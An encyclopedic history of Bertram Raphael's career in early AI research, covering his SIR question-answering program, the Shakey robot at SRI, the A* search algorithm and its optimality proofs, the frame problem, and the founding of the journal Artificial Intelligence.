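# Bertram Raphael: His Career in Early Artificial Intelligence

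## Doctoral work at MIT and the SIR program, to 1964

Bertram Raphael (born 1936) is an American computer scientist who worked on artificial intelligence (AI) in its first two decades. As a doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), he wrote SIR (Semantic Information Retrieval), one of the first programs to accept facts typed in simple English and answer questions about them. He then joined the Stanford Research Institute (SRI) in Menlo Park, California. There he worked on the mobile robot Shakey, co-invented the A* search algorithm, which finds the shortest path to a goal, and directed the institute's Artificial Intelligence Center. In 1976 he published a book on AI, *The Thinking Computer*. He worked on stored knowledge, search and robots when the basic methods for each were still new.

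### Training and the MIT group

Raphael earned a bachelor's degree in physics from Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute in 1957 and a master's in applied mathematics from Brown University in 1959. In *SIR* (Raphael, 1964), his thesis for an MIT doctorate in mathematics, he dated his interest in computing to 1959. Before and during the doctorate he worked for RCA, an electronics company; Bolt, Beranek and Newman, a consulting firm; and the RAND Corporation, a research institute in California where he also taught at two summer schools.

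Raphael's supervisor was Marvin Minsky, who had founded MIT's AI group with John McCarthy at the end of the 1950s. Minsky recalled that the two men got their first room by mentioning in a corridor that they needed space and some graduate students (quoted in Nilsson, 2010).

Most AI programs of the time solved problems by search. The Logic Theorist, which Allen Newell, J. C. Shaw and Herbert Simon wrote in the mid-1950s, repeatedly transformed logical axioms until it produced the theorem it was trying to prove. Because the number of possible transformations grows quickly, the program used heuristics, rules of thumb for picking the steps most likely to lead to a proof. Programs for checkers and chess also relied on heuristics. All these programs worked with simple data, such as a formula or a board position. In the early 1960s several doctoral students, some of them Minsky's, began to write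 programs that held much richer information about their subject, in what Nilsson calls semantic representations. Thomas Evans's program solved geometric analogies of the kind found in intelligence tests, while Raphael worked on storing everyday facts.

Much of the money came from the US Defense Department's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), set up partly in response to the Soviet satellite Sputnik. In 1962 ARPA opened an office for computing research. The office's first director, J. C. R. Licklider, funded Project MAC, a large computing programme at MIT that began in July 1963 and included the AI group. Project MAC and the MIT Computation Center supported Raphael's thesis.

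The group's working language was LISP, which McCarthy began building in the autumn of 1958. Until then, computer data had mostly been numbers in tables of fixed size. A LISP program works on lists of symbols, which can contain other lists, and takes up memory only as the lists grow. A LISP function can also call itself, which makes it easy to write a search through a branching structure. Raphael preferred LISP to IPL and COMIT. IPL, the older language of Newell, Shaw and Simon, left the programmer to keep track of storage. COMIT, a language for handling strings of text, had no direct way to represent trees and nested lists. He had at first used COMIT to translate the English sentences and LISP for everything else, but dropped COMIT when he found that LISP could do both jobs.

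Raphael and Daniel Bobrow, another of Minsky's students, compared list-processing languages in a paper for *Communications of the ACM*. Raphael also wrote a chapter with L. Lombardi on LISP as the language for an "incremental computer". Both works were due to appear in May 1964. He lectured at UCLA in the summers of 1963 and 1964, and a LISP course there brought him to SRI's attention.

### What Raphael meant by "understand"

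In *Computer Representation of Semantic Information* (1963), a memo connected with his thesis research, Raphael argued that machine translation, information retrieval and learning machines had all met the same obstacle, the lack of a good way to define and encode the meaning of a text in a computer. He argued that researchers had mostly found ways to avoid the problem.

In his thesis, Raphael defined "understand" in terms of behaviour. A computer understands if it can converse intelligently, which means remembering what a person tells it, answering questions, and making responses that a human observer considers reasonable. It must also recognise what follows logically from its facts, and find the facts relevant to a question in a large store. He thought all of this depended chiefly on a suitable internal representation, which he called the model.

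Earlier question-answering programs had gone to one of two extremes. SAD-SAM, by Robert Lindsay, converted sentences straight into a family tree, which made questions about kinship almost trivial to answer but discarded everything else in the text. SYNTHEX, by Robert Simmons and colleagues, kept an encyclopedia in its original wording and had to do elaborate grammatical analysis for every question. Raphael wanted a form of storage general enough for many subjects but specific enough to make answering easy, with the work divided between storing information and answering questions.

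### From a sentence to a stored link

SIR interpreted English sentences using an ordered list of rules rather than a grammar. Each rule consisted of a sentence format, its variables, a test for each variable, and an action. Raphael illustrated this with the sentence "A boy is a person" and the format X IS A Y. The program checked that the fixed words IS and A occurred in the right order, then assigned "a boy" to X and "a person" to Y. A test checked that each phrase consisted of an indefinite article and one other word, and passed on the other word. The action then received BOY and PERSON and recorded that the set of boys is a subset of the set of persons. If a test failed, the program tried the next rule. When Raphael typed "Who is president of the United States", no rule matched, and SIR printed STATEMENT FORM NOT RECOGNIZED.

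SIR stored facts on LISP property lists. Every LISP symbol can carry a list of attributes and their values, and SIR used the attributes to name relations and the values to name the related words. Most relations have a different meaning in each direction, so the program stored each fact twice, once on each word's list. When a fact included a number, as in "a person has two hands", the value was itself a small property list that could hold the number. SIR began with no information about any noun. As Nilsson points out, Raphael could have consistently used X13F27 in place of JOHN.

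SIR started with knowledge of relations, which was built into its program code. Raphael added the relations one at a time: set inclusion, part and whole, the number of parts, set membership, left-to-right position, and ownership. For each he wrote new formats and separate routines for storing and searching. The question routine for set inclusion, for example, follows links upward from one word. If it reaches the other word, it prints YES. If the path runs only in the opposite direction, it prints SOMETIMES, and if there is no path at all, it prints INSUFFICIENT INFORMATION. After Raphael typed that every keypunch-operator is a girl and any girl is a person, SIR answered SOMETIMES when asked whether a person is a girl, and INSUFFICIENT INFORMATION when asked whether a monkey is a keypunch-operator. It could not answer "no" to the second question because it had no way to determine whether its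 facts were complete.

### How many fingers does John have?

The sample dialogue that opens the thesis brings these pieces together. Raphael also printed it in a debugging mode in which SIR reported the links it made and used, so a reader can follow the reasoning. Four of his sentences produced these links:

| Fact typed | Link on one word's list | Link on the other word's list | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
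| Every boy is a person | BOY: SUPERSET is PERSON | PERSON: SUBSET is BOY | none |
| A finger is part of a hand | FINGER: SUPERPART-OF-EACH is HAND | HAND: SUBPART-OF-EACH is FINGER | none yet |
| There are two hands on each person | HAND: SUPERPART-OF-EACH is PERSON | PERSON: SUBPART-OF-EACH is HAND | 2 |
| John is a boy | JOHN: MEMBER is BOY | BOY: ELEMENTS is JOHN | none |

Raphael put the question about John's fingers three times. On the first occasion he had not yet typed that John is a boy. JOHN had no links, and SIR replied that it did not know whether a finger is part of John. On the second, with all four facts in place, the search went as follows:

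1. Starting from FINGER, the program follows the SUPERPART-OF-EACH links to HAND and from there to PERSON.
2. It looks up the sets that JOHN belongs to and finds BOY.
3. It runs the set-inclusion routine on BOY and PERSON, and the SUPERSET link gives YES. John is therefore a person, and persons have fingers by way of hands.
4. It collects the number attached to each part link on the path. The link from HAND to PERSON carries a 2, and the link from FINGER to HAND carries nothing.

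SIR therefore printed a question about how many fingers there are per hand. Raphael typed that every hand has five fingers, and the program added a 5 to the existing link. The third time he asked how many fingers John has, it multiplied 5 by 2 and printed 10, without ever having stored a fact about John's fingers.

Nilsson quotes Minsky admiring how the direct links almost physically chained together the immediate consequences of the facts. Nilsson classes SIR as an early semantic network, a store of knowledge made of nodes and labelled connections. Margaret Masterman in Cambridge had already used one for machine translation in 1961.

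### Ambiguous words and exceptions

Raphael used the verb "to have" for a small experiment in ambiguity, since it can mean owning something or having it as a part. SIR chose between the two meanings, where it could, by using links already in its model. Raphael typed that a chain is part of a bicycle, and then that the power-saw has a chain. The model recorded chains only as parts, so the program interpreted "has" as "has as parts". He then typed that John owns a chain and that Dick has a chain. The model now recorded chains as both parts and possessions, so the program looked for a similarity between Dick and the things already linked to chains. Dick and John were both persons, and John was an owner, so it chose "owns". It found no such similarity for a cuckoo-clock with a chain and printed a request to rephrase. Raphael conceded that the order of the sentences mattered. If he had typed the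 sentence about Dick before the one about John, SIR would have misinterpreted it, though he thought a person meeting a new word in that way would make a similar mistake.

He also let specific facts override general ones, under what he called the exception principle. In the thesis example, every hand has five fingers, a person has two hands, and Tom, Dick and Harry are boys. Raphael then typed that Tom has nine fingers and that Dick has one hand. SIR always checked an individual's own property list before turning to the sets he belonged to. It found Tom's 9 fingers directly. For Dick, it combined his one hand with the general figure of five fingers per hand to get 5. Harry had no specific facts listed, so SIR used the general figures and calculated 10.

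In ordinary logic, "every person has ten fingers" and "Tom is a person with nine" contradict each other, and any statement can be proved from a contradiction. Raphael acknowledged that, from the standpoint of formal logic, his deduction rules and stored facts might well be inconsistent, and that the answers depended on the order in which the program tried the rules. He defended this departure from logic by saying that people seem to reason this way and that he wanted the computer to communicate as naturally as possible. Nilsson, later Raphael's colleague at SRI, calls SIR the first AI system to use the principle. He connects it with the later study of default reasoning and nonmonotonic logics, in which a new fact can cancel an earlier conclusion. SIR was not based on such a theory and relied on a fixed order of search.

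### The limits of SIR

Raphael judged SIR more "intelligent" than any other existing question-answering system. His evidence was a set of sample conversations and a comparison of features with six earlier programs, but he did not run them all on a common set of questions. The conversations do support his judgment by his own definition of understanding, though only within a very small domain. He acknowledged that format matching avoided the problem of natural language and could never cover a large part of English. Users could not use subordinate clauses, adjectives, conjunctions or commas. He also wondered whether SIR might resemble human thinking about facts, but left that question to psychological experiments that nobody had yet designed.

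The program took about a second per statement on an IBM 7094, a large computer of the day, and almost filled its memory. To save space, Raphael wrote an operation that deleted any link the program could deduce from others. In his test case it removed more than half the links, and SIR could still answer the same questions, but some answers took much longer.

The way the relations affected one another was a bigger problem than memory. A question about parts may depend on set inclusion, and one about ownership may depend on parts. Each relation had its own routines, so whenever Raphael added a relation, he had to work out which existing ones it affected and rewrite all their routines. He had not managed this everywhere. In a case like those he described, SIR could not conclude that Smith owns an engine from the facts that Smith owns a car and an engine is part of every car. Search time could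 also grow exponentially. Raphael thought the loose collection of routines had been right for an experiment, because he could change one piece at a time, but that SIR was now close to the point of diminishing returns.

### SIR1, the proposed successor

His remedy drew on the predicate calculus, a formal logic for stating that relations hold between objects. It has symbols for "for every" (∀) and "there exists" (∃), and fixed rules for deriving new statements from old ones. Raphael used this notation to write down what each of SIR's routines for yes-or-no questions in effect deduced. This gave him a table of 23 rules, many of them variations on one another.

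He noticed that much of the repetition came from sets. SIR treated "a nose is part of every person" as a basic relation between two sets, and so needed special rules for what happens when one set lies inside another. In the proposed system, SIR1, the basic relation of part to whole holds only between individuals, and the statement about sets becomes a formula built from it:

(∀β ∈ person)(∃α ∈ nose) partb[α; β]

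The formula means that for every β in the set of persons, some α in the set of noses is part of β. If every professor is a person, then any professor is in the set of persons, so some nose is part of that professor. This follows from the meaning of "for every", so the special rule is no longer needed. Raphael showed in an appendix that all 23 rules follow in this way from a short list of axioms, such as the axiom that if one thing is to the right of another, the second is not to the right of the first. The missing inference about cars and engines would take one more statement and no reprogramming.

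A single proof program could then replace all the separate routines for yes-or-no questions. Because the model contains finitely many objects, the program could always reach an answer by expanding each "for every" into a chain of "and" and each "there exists" into a chain of "or", then checking the result with a truth table. Raphael dismissed this method as impractical because every question would involve every object and link. He proposed a heuristic prover patterned on the Logic Theorist. It would start with the axioms and links on the property lists of the words and relations in the question, and add more distant facts only if the proof failed. The axioms would be in the model, so a user could change how the system reasoned by giving it new statements.

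In SIR1, different selections of facts could still produce different answers where there were exceptions, and Raphael could only recommend starting with the most closely related facts. "How many" and "where" questions would still need their own procedures, which he planned to write in LISP with calls to the prover. SIR1 was still a design on paper when he submitted the thesis, although he wrote that if he were starting again he would be inclined to skip SIR and program the general system. In June 1964 he took a research post at the University of California, Berkeley. He returned to question answering by theorem proving after he moved to SRI.

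## Joining SRI: the robot Shakey and the A* algorithm, 1963 to 1969

Charles Rosen, who led a research group at SRI, took Raphael's summer LISP course at UCLA. Rosen was a Canadian-born electrical engineer who had worked on transistors at General Electric before moving to SRI in the late 1950s. *In Memoriam Charles Rosen, Norman Nielsen, and Saul Amarel* (2003), by Hart, Nilsson and colleagues, describes the neural-network machines his group built, which learned to classify patterns from examples. The last of these machines, MINOS III, sorted the symbols on army maps and read hand-printed characters on programmers' coding sheets.

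In November 1963 Rosen wrote a memo proposing a mobile "automaton" that would combine the pattern recognition of neural networks with reasoning programs like those MIT, Stanford and Carnegie were developing. Nils Nilsson, who had joined SRI in 1961 after three years of radar research in the Air Force, prepared the group's first proposal to the Defense Department in April 1964. The group hired Minsky as a consultant, and he spent two weeks at SRI that August. In November Ivan Sutherland, who then ran ARPA's computing office, issued a statement of the work he wanted. He left before ARPA and SRI had agreed on a contract, which complicated the negotiations.

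Raphael spent the academic year at Berkeley and accepted an offer from SRI in April 1965. According to Nilsson, the group hired him for his expertise in AI. Its own experience was mainly in pattern recognition. Peter Hart joined soon afterwards with a new doctorate from Stanford and worked on route-finding and computer vision.

The Rome Air Development Center administered the ARPA contract, which started on 17 March 1966. Nilsson had served at the center, an Air Force laboratory in New York State. At a 2017 ceremony covered in IEEE Spectrum's *SRI's Pioneering Mobile Robot Shakey Honored as IEEE Milestone*, Nilsson recalled that the first contract was worth about $300,000 and ran for about 18 months. Its military purpose was reconnaissance. He remembered that someone had imagined dropping the robot on a road in China to count tanks.

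Rosen's scientific aim was broader. Hart describes the project in *Shakey* (Kuipers, Feigenbaum and colleagues, 2017) as a test bed for combining every branch of AI in one system. The project's first report, from 1966, set similarly general goals for the robot, which was to solve incompletely specified problems and improve with training. Nilsson reprinted parts of that report in *Shakey the Robot* (1984).

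### The robot and its software

The team adopted four ground rules in 1966. A full-scale computer would control the vehicle in real time. The hardware would stay simple so the researchers could concentrate on a hierarchy of programs for planning and action. They would do no extensive research on vision. The robot's surroundings would be large, which would force them to find efficient ways to represent the world. They soon had to give up the rule about vision. Hart recalls that they had expected to use existing vision programs but found very little available.

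The vehicle was a rack of electronics on wheels, with no arm. It had two motors, one driving the wheel on each side. A movable head carried a television camera and an optical range finder, and touch sensors like a cat's whiskers detected collisions. The robot moved through rooms containing large boxes and wedges, some of which it could push. The team painted some surfaces red, because red looked dark to the camera but still reflected enough light for the range finder. The vehicle shook when it stopped abruptly. The Computer History Museum quotes Rosen as recalling that the group spent a month considering names, including Greek ones, before someone suggested Shakey.

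The computer was too large to travel with the robot. At first a cable connected the two, and later a pair of radio links carried commands and television pictures. The first complete system, finished in 1969, ran on an SDS-940, an early commercial time-sharing computer. The team then moved to a larger PDP-10, with a PDP-15 to handle communication with the robot, rewrote much of the software, and completed a second system in 1971.

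Nilsson's history describes the software of this later system as three layers. Programs in the lowest layer drove the motors and read the sensors. The middle layer carried out actions such as moving to a given position, and tried again if something went wrong. The top layer planned sequences of these actions. Hart counts four layers because he separates the planner from the program that supervised its plans. The project's own report has five because it also includes the vehicle.

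Other members of the group designed many of the best-known parts of this software. Richard Fikes and Nilsson wrote the later planner, and Nilsson and Richard Duda devised the format for the middle-layer actions. Nilsson writes that Raphael was directing the work on Shakey when the group began working on route-finding. Raphael's clearest technical contributions in these years were to question answering and search.

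### Question answering by theorem proving

At SRI, Raphael worked with Cordell Green on answering questions by proving theorems, the approach Raphael had proposed for SIR1. Green's systems used resolution, a general method of proof by contradiction, instead of the heuristic prover planned for SIR1. The program adds the opposite of the statement to be proved to its stock of facts, then combines pairs of statements that contain opposite claims. If this produces a contradiction, the original statement must follow from the facts.

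In an example in the style of SIR, the facts are that every boy is a person and that John is a boy, and the question is whether John is a person. The program adds "John is not a person". Combined with the first fact, this gives "John is not a boy", which contradicts the second fact, so the answer is yes. The same procedure works for any relation that a user can describe in logic, as Raphael had wanted for SIR1.

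The method also gave Shakey its first planner. The team used Green's question-answering program QA3 with the situation calculus, a notation in which each fact holds in a particular situation and each action leads from one situation to another. To get the robot into a distant room, they had QA3 try to prove that there was a situation in which the robot was in that room. A successful proof described that situation by listing the actions that led to it, and this list was the plan.

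In practice QA3 could produce only plans of two or three steps, because longer ones exhausted the computer's memory. Pushing a box changes the position of that box, but the program also needed statements that every other box stayed where it was, and it had to reason with them at every step. This is the frame problem, the difficulty of representing what an action leaves unchanged. Around 1970 the team replaced QA3 with STRIPS, the planner by Fikes and Nilsson, which treated every fact as unchanged unless an action's description listed it for deletion. Kuipers and colleagues name Green's 1969 paper on resolution and question answering as one of the two main sources of STRIPS, but they do not mention Raphael's part in that line of work.

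### The origin of A*

Moving around a single room required a different kind of search. Shakey kept a grid map of the obstacles, and the team calculated possible waypoints near the corners of each obstacle. The waypoints and the unobstructed straight lines between them formed a graph, with the waypoints as nodes and the lines as arcs. The problem was to find the shortest path through the graph from the robot's position to its goal.

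*A Formal Basis for the Heuristic Determination of Minimum Cost Paths* (Hart, Nilsson and Raphael, 1968) distinguished two existing approaches to such problems. Mathematicians had methods that always found a minimum-cost path, but they paid less attention to how much computing the methods needed. AI researchers used knowledge of the particular problem to reduce the search, but generally could not prove that the result was the best one. Hart, Nilsson and Raphael set out to combine the two approaches.

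Nilsson's history describes what each man contributed. Nilsson knew of a sliding-tile puzzle program by James Doran and Donald Michie that ranked positions by the estimated difficulty of reaching the goal. For Shakey, he suggested using the straight-line distance to the goal, ignoring obstacles. Raphael then observed that adding the distance already travelled to this estimate would give a better score. When they described the idea to Hart, he went home and stared at the wall for more than an hour. He concluded that the method would always find a shortest path if the estimate never exceeded the true remaining distance, and he thought that no comparable method could search less. The three worked out the proofs together, though Nilsson believes that Hart and Raphael did most of the work on them.

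Hart's recollection in IEEE Spectrum agrees with this but is less specific, because it does not separate the distance estimate from the sum as Nilsson's does. Hart said that Raphael and Nilsson "cooked this thing up between them" and that he came in thinking they could prove it. The two accounts are not fully independent, since Nilsson relied on what Hart told him in 2006 to describe Hart's part. But Nilsson credits Raphael with the decisive change to Nilsson's own proposal, which makes his testimony on that point more credible.

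### How A* searches

For each node n that it reaches, A* calculates a score:

f(n) = g(n) + h(n)

Here g(n) is the cost of the cheapest path found so far from the start to n, and h(n) is the estimate of the cost from n to the goal. At the goal itself h is 0. To expand a node means to generate all the nodes that an arc from it leads to. A node is "open" while it waits for expansion and "closed" afterwards. The search runs as follows:

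1. Mark the start as open and calculate its score.
2. Choose the open node with the lowest f. In a tie, prefer a goal.
3. If the chosen node is a goal, stop and trace the path back to the start.
4. Otherwise close the node and expand it. Calculate a score for each node this generates and open any that are new. If the search has found a cheaper path to a node it already knows, record the lower cost, and reopen the node if it was closed. Return to step 2.

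A small example shows what each part of the score does. Two routes lead from a start S to a goal G. The route through A is 2 units long from S to A and 6 from A to G, 8 in total. The route through B is 3 units long from S to B and 4 from B to G, 7 in total. The estimates are h(A) = 3 and h(B) = 4.

| Ranking | Scores after expanding S | Scores after expanding A | Path returned |
|---|---|---|---|
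| h alone, h(B) = 4 | A 3, B 4 | G 0, B 4 | S–A–G, cost 8 |
| g + h, h(B) = 4 | A 5, B 7 | B 7, G 8 | S–B–G, cost 7 |
| g + h, h(B) = 6 | A 5, B 9 | G 8, B 9 | S–A–G, cost 8 |

With h alone, the search goes to A because A appears closer to the goal. It then finds G, whose estimate is 0, and stops without expanding B. A* also expands A first, but gives G a score of 8 by that route. B has a score of 7, so A* expands B next. This reveals a better path to G, and A* lowers G's score to 7 before selecting G.

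In the last row, h(B) is 6, although the true remaining cost from B is 4. This gives B a score of 9, so A* chooses G, which has a score of 8, and misses the lower-cost path. An overestimate of 4.5 would not cause this error, because B would have a score of 7.5 and A* would still expand it before stopping.

### Why A* finds a cheapest path

Hart's condition, that h never exceeds the true remaining cost at any node, rules out such failures. Let C be the cost of a lowest-cost path from the start to a goal. The proof shows that, under this condition, there is always an open node on a lowest-cost path with a score no higher than C until A* stops.

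At the beginning, this node is the start. Later, it is the node on a lowest-cost path that follows the last closed node whose true minimum cost A* has found. When A* expanded that closed node, it also found the minimum cost of the next one, which must still be open. The open node's g is exact and its h is not too high, so its f is at most C. If A* has reached a goal by a higher-cost path, that goal's f is the full cost of the path, which is greater than C. A* must therefore choose the open node on the lowest-cost path before it can stop at that goal. In the example, B is that open node, with a score of 7 against 8 for G.

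To show that the search also ends, Hart, Nilsson and Raphael assumed that every arc costs at least some fixed positive amount. Any node more than a certain number of steps from the start then has a score above C, so A* never expands it. Within that distance, A* can reopen each node only a finite number of times.

The estimate can be 0 everywhere, since 0 is never too high. A* then ranks nodes by g alone and still finds an optimal path, but nothing guides the search toward the goal. With a higher estimate that is still never too high, A* generally expands fewer nodes. On a road map, the straight-line distance meets this condition because no road between two cities can be shorter.

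### Publication and the 1972 correction

Hart, Nilsson and Raphael had written up the work by June 1967 in a 24-page SRI report with the same title as their later article. Nilsson's history dates the first written account six months too late, to a report he wrote with Rosen. The article appeared in *IEEE Transactions on Systems Science and Cybernetics* in July 1968. Hart says the most prestigious journals had rejected it. He suspects that their editors sent it to mathematicians, who had little interest in proofs about finite graphs, though the published proof does not require the whole graph to be finite. Hart also connects the rejections with Raphael's later role in founding the journal *Artificial Intelligence*.

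The article also made a claim about efficiency. Raphael and his coauthors compared A* with other algorithms that always find a cheapest path and have no better information about the remaining cost. They argued that if no two nodes have the same score, any such algorithm must expand every node that A* expands. Suppose A* expands a node n with a score below C and another algorithm skips it. Given that algorithm's information, the remaining cost from n could be as low as h(n), which would make a path through n cheaper than C. On a graph where that was true, the algorithm would miss the cheapest path. When scores are equal, another algorithm may happen to expand fewer nodes than A*, but only by skipping nodes whose score is exactly C.

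For this proof the authors added a consistency assumption. The estimate at a node m must not exceed the cost of travelling from m to another node n plus the estimate at n:

h(m) ≤ k(m, n) + h(n)

Here k(m, n) is the cost of the cheapest path from m to n. In their example of an inconsistent estimate, the start has an estimate of 8 and a node 6 units away has an estimate of 1. If at least 8 units remain from the start, at least 2 must remain from the second node. Straight-line distances are always consistent. With consistent estimates, A* has already found the cheapest path to any node it closes, so it never needs to reopen one.

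Ron Colman, a professor at California State University, Fullerton, wrote to Hart, Nilsson and Raphael that their proof of efficiency did not seem to use the consistency assumption. They agreed, and in *Correction to "A Formal Basis for the Heuristic Determination of Minimum Cost Paths"* (1972) they thanked him and stated that the result held under more general conditions than they had thought. They kept the assumption only for the result that the algorithm never reopens nodes.

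### What the efficiency result establishes

Dechter and Pearl (1985), in *Generalized Best-First Search Strategies and the Optimality of A\**, showed that the correction was itself wrong and that the efficiency result does need consistent estimates. The original argument assumed that a rival algorithm could safely skip a node only by using outside information, but it can also use information found elsewhere in the graph.

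Their counterexample has a node J1 with an estimated remaining cost of 1 and a node J2 with an estimate of 20. An arc of cost 1 leads from J2 to J1. Since 20 is not an overestimate, the remaining cost from J1 must be at least 19. A rival algorithm that examines J2 can infer this and skip J1, because it already has a lower-cost solution. A* ranks J1 by its estimate of 1, expands it immediately, and then expands many nodes beyond it.

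But the rival expands J2, which A* avoids. Dechter and Pearl proved that this trade-off is unavoidable when estimates are never too high but may be inconsistent, except in certain cases involving ties. Any algorithm that skips a node A* has to expand must, on the same problem, expand one that A* avoids. So no single algorithm is best on every problem of this kind. They also confirmed the original result for consistent estimates, that every rival that finds optimal paths whenever estimates are not too high must expand all the nodes A* cannot avoid. Of the nodes A* expands, such a rival can skip only those with a score exactly equal to C.

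In 2017 Hart summarised the result by saying that A* "does the minimum amount of computation". That is too broad, because the theorem concerns the number of nodes expanded, not running time or memory. Hart, Nilsson and Raphael had recognised part of this problem in 1968, when they pointed out that calculating a precise estimate might take more work than expanding a few extra nodes. If x and y are the horizontal and vertical distances to the goal, the straight-line distance is √(x² + y²). The estimate (x + y)/2 is never higher and avoids the square root, so it may reduce the total work even though A* expands more nodes. They also suggested x + y for users willing to accept an occasional path that is not optimal.

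The comparison also leaves out bidirectional methods, which search from the start and the goal at once, because Dechter and Pearl considered only algorithms that search outwards from the start. *Bidirectional Dijkstra's Algorithm is Instance-Optimal* (2024) proves that one such method is optimal among all correct algorithms, measured by the number of arcs examined, when no further information about the graph is available. A* often outperforms this method in practice because it has such information in the estimate h.

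## Directing the AI Center and teaching in Vienna, 1970 to 1974

Raphael moved into management around the time the group began rewriting Shakey's software for a larger computer. According to biographical summaries that draw on his IEEE oral history, he led the Shakey project in 1970 and 1971 and the whole Artificial Intelligence Center (AI Center) from 1970 to 1973. Nilsson, however, writes that Raphael was already directing the work on Shakey when he, Nilsson and Hart devised A*, in 1967 at the latest.

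The project's own reports fit the later dates better. Nilsson cites six of them:

| Date | Title | First-named author |
|---|---|---|
| December 1967 | Application of Intelligent Automata to Reconnaissance | Rosen |
| February 1969 | Research on Intelligent Automata | Nilsson |
| November 1969 | Application of Intelligent Automata to Reconnaissance | Coles |
| April 1971 | Research and Applications – Artificial Intelligence | Raphael |
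| December 1971 | Research and Applications – Artificial Intelligence | Raphael |
| December 1972 | Artificial Intelligence – Research and Applications | Hart |

The first-named author was not necessarily the project leader, but the change from Raphael to Hart matches Hart's account in the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Peter Hart* (2019) that he led the project at its peak and took over the AI Center not long afterwards. Raphael may have had an informal role in 1967, or Nilsson may have dated Raphael's later post too early.

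The Computer History Museum credits Rosen with leading the Shakey team from 1966 to 1972. Rosen had conceived the project, and Hart remembers him as head of the AI Group and, after SRI renamed it, the AI Center. A technical note from October 1970 still carries the older name. If the IEEE dates are right, Raphael probably succeeded Rosen soon after the name change.

### The work of the center

Hart recalled that the Shakey team probably shrank over the years, because most of the hardware engineers left once they had built the vehicle. There was so little earlier research that team members could move to a new specialty every couple of years and still contribute. Nilsson's *The SRI Artificial Intelligence Center* (1984) describes a group that relied largely on Defense Department money but often did more academic and basic work than some prominent university laboratories. Visiting doctoral students,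 mainly from Stanford, played a large part in the group.

While Raphael was in charge, the group completed the second version of Shakey's software. It included a new table that listed what each action in a plan required and what it should achieve. Nilsson credits the table to John Munson, Fikes, Hart and himself. A supervising program, PLANEX, used the table to detect when something had gone wrong and to get the robot back on course. The group also found a way to reuse plans. For example, a plan to move from position (3,7) to position (8,14) became a plan to move between any two positions, after a check that the general plan would still work.

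Raphael continued to do some research of his own. He and a colleague compiled *Bibliography on Computer Semantics* (Raphael and Robinson, 1972), a reading list on the subject of his thesis. It has more than 200 entries, almost all published after 1964, the year he finished SIR.

### The frame problem

QA3, the theorem-proving program that made Shakey's first plans, had to reason about everything an action left unchanged. McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described this difficulty in 1969 and called it the frame problem because they imagined groups of facts as belonging to a "frame of reference", like the coordinate systems of physics. Raphael discussed it in *The Frame Problem in Problem-Solving Systems* (1970).

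Suppose that Shakey's model contains the following facts, and that the robot pushes BOX1 from room R1 through an open doorway into room R2:

| Stored fact before the push | After the push |
|---|---|
| BOX1 is in R1 | False |
| The robot is in R1 | False, because it moved with the box |
| BOX2 is in R1 | Still true |
| Doorway D1 joins R1 and R2 | Still true |
| The robot can push BOX1 | Still true |
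| BOX1 is next to BOX2 | False, although BOX2 has not moved |

A person could fill in the right-hand column at once. A program using the situation calculus cannot, because the push creates a new situation, and the program knows only what its statements about pushing imply about it. The programmer therefore has to add statements such as this one, for any two different boxes x and b:

at(x, p, s) → at(x, p, push(b, q, s))

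If box x is at place p and the robot pushes another box, b, then x is still at p afterwards. This rule covers BOX2, but the doorway needs another statement. The rule also fails if x is on top of b. The program must apply such statements at every step, so if a plan has six actions and the last one depends on BOX2's position, the program may have to prove five times that the box has not moved. Shakey's model contained nearly 200 facts.

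Raphael defined the problem broadly, as the difficulty of creating and maintaining a suitable context of information at each stage of solving a problem. He offered no solution, writing that research was still under way and that he wanted to sketch the approaches people were pursuing and invite readers to suggest improvements.

One method, which Green had introduced and QA3 used, included a term for the state of the world in logical statements. Raphael described this method's main disadvantages in a companion paper, *Robot Problem Solving Without State Variables* (1970). After every change of state, the program had to re-establish all the unchanged facts, including irrelevant ones. Its speed also depended heavily on which objects and relations the programmer chose to describe the world.

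Fikes and Nilsson avoided most of this work in STRIPS by editing a single list of current facts. Each action has preconditions, a list of facts to delete, and a list of facts to add. For the push, the program deletes the old locations of BOX1 and the robot, adds the new ones, and copies everything else. Carl Hewitt at MIT had been building similar operations into a programming language called PLANNER a year or so earlier. On the PDP-10, STRIPS could typically produce a plan of about six actions in two minutes.

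The disadvantage is that the programmer must foresee every fact an action might make false. If the deletion list for pushing omits "BOX1 is next to BOX2", that statement stays in the model after it has stopped being true, and a later plan may depend on it. In his part of the article by Kuipers and colleagues, Nilsson calls the STRIPS rules a "practical solution" and notes that most modern planners still use them or something derived from them.

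Philosophers later found a more general question in the frame problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* explains that they ask how people can make decisions based on what is relevant without first considering everything that is not. Raphael was writing about computer programs, but his definition comes close to this question because it emphasizes a suitable context.

### The journal *Artificial Intelligence*

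Raphael also co-founded the journal *Artificial Intelligence*, which began publication in 1970. At the 2017 ceremony for Shakey, Hart told a story about its origin, which IEEE Spectrum reported. He said that Raphael was so irritated after several journals rejected the A* paper that he founded a new one "just so he could publish it".

This story cannot be right as told, because the A* paper appeared in an IEEE journal in July 1968, about a year and a half before *Artificial Intelligence* could have printed anything. Hart himself ended the story by saying that the paper eventually came out in an IEEE publication. The rejections may still have helped convince Raphael that the field needed its own journal, but Hart is the only source for that. In his longer account for the Computer History Museum, Hart named two journals of the Association for Computing Machinery that he thought had rejected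 the paper and recalled an editor who had received three negative reviews, but he did not mention the new journal.

*Artificial Intelligence* did soon publish work close to the rejected paper. Its third issue, in autumn 1970, included an article by Ira Pohl on heuristic search as path-finding in a graph, and one by Claude Brice and Claude Fennema on the method Shakey used to divide camera images into regions. Raphael wrote an article on resolution with Robert Yates and Timothy Hart for the December issue. The paper on STRIPS followed in 1971. The journal grew from one volume of 300 pages in 1970 to six volumes and almost 2,400 pages in 1991, according to Bobrow's *Artificial intelligence in perspective* (1993).

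### Shakey in *Life* magazine

The American magazine *Life* introduced the robot to a general audience in its 20 November 1970 issue, with the article *Shaky, the first electronic person* (Darrach, 1970). The subtitle described "the fascinating and fearsome reality of a machine with a mind of its own". The journalist, Brad Darrach, compared the robot to an ice-cream van in need of paint. He reported that the young scientist who showed him round had called it the first electronic person, apparently in complete seriousness.

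Darrach also quoted Minsky, Raphael's former supervisor, as predicting a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being in three to eight years. *This week in The History of AI*, a web page from AIWS.net, reproduces the forecast, which put human-level AI between 1973 and 1978. No one had built such a machine by 1978.

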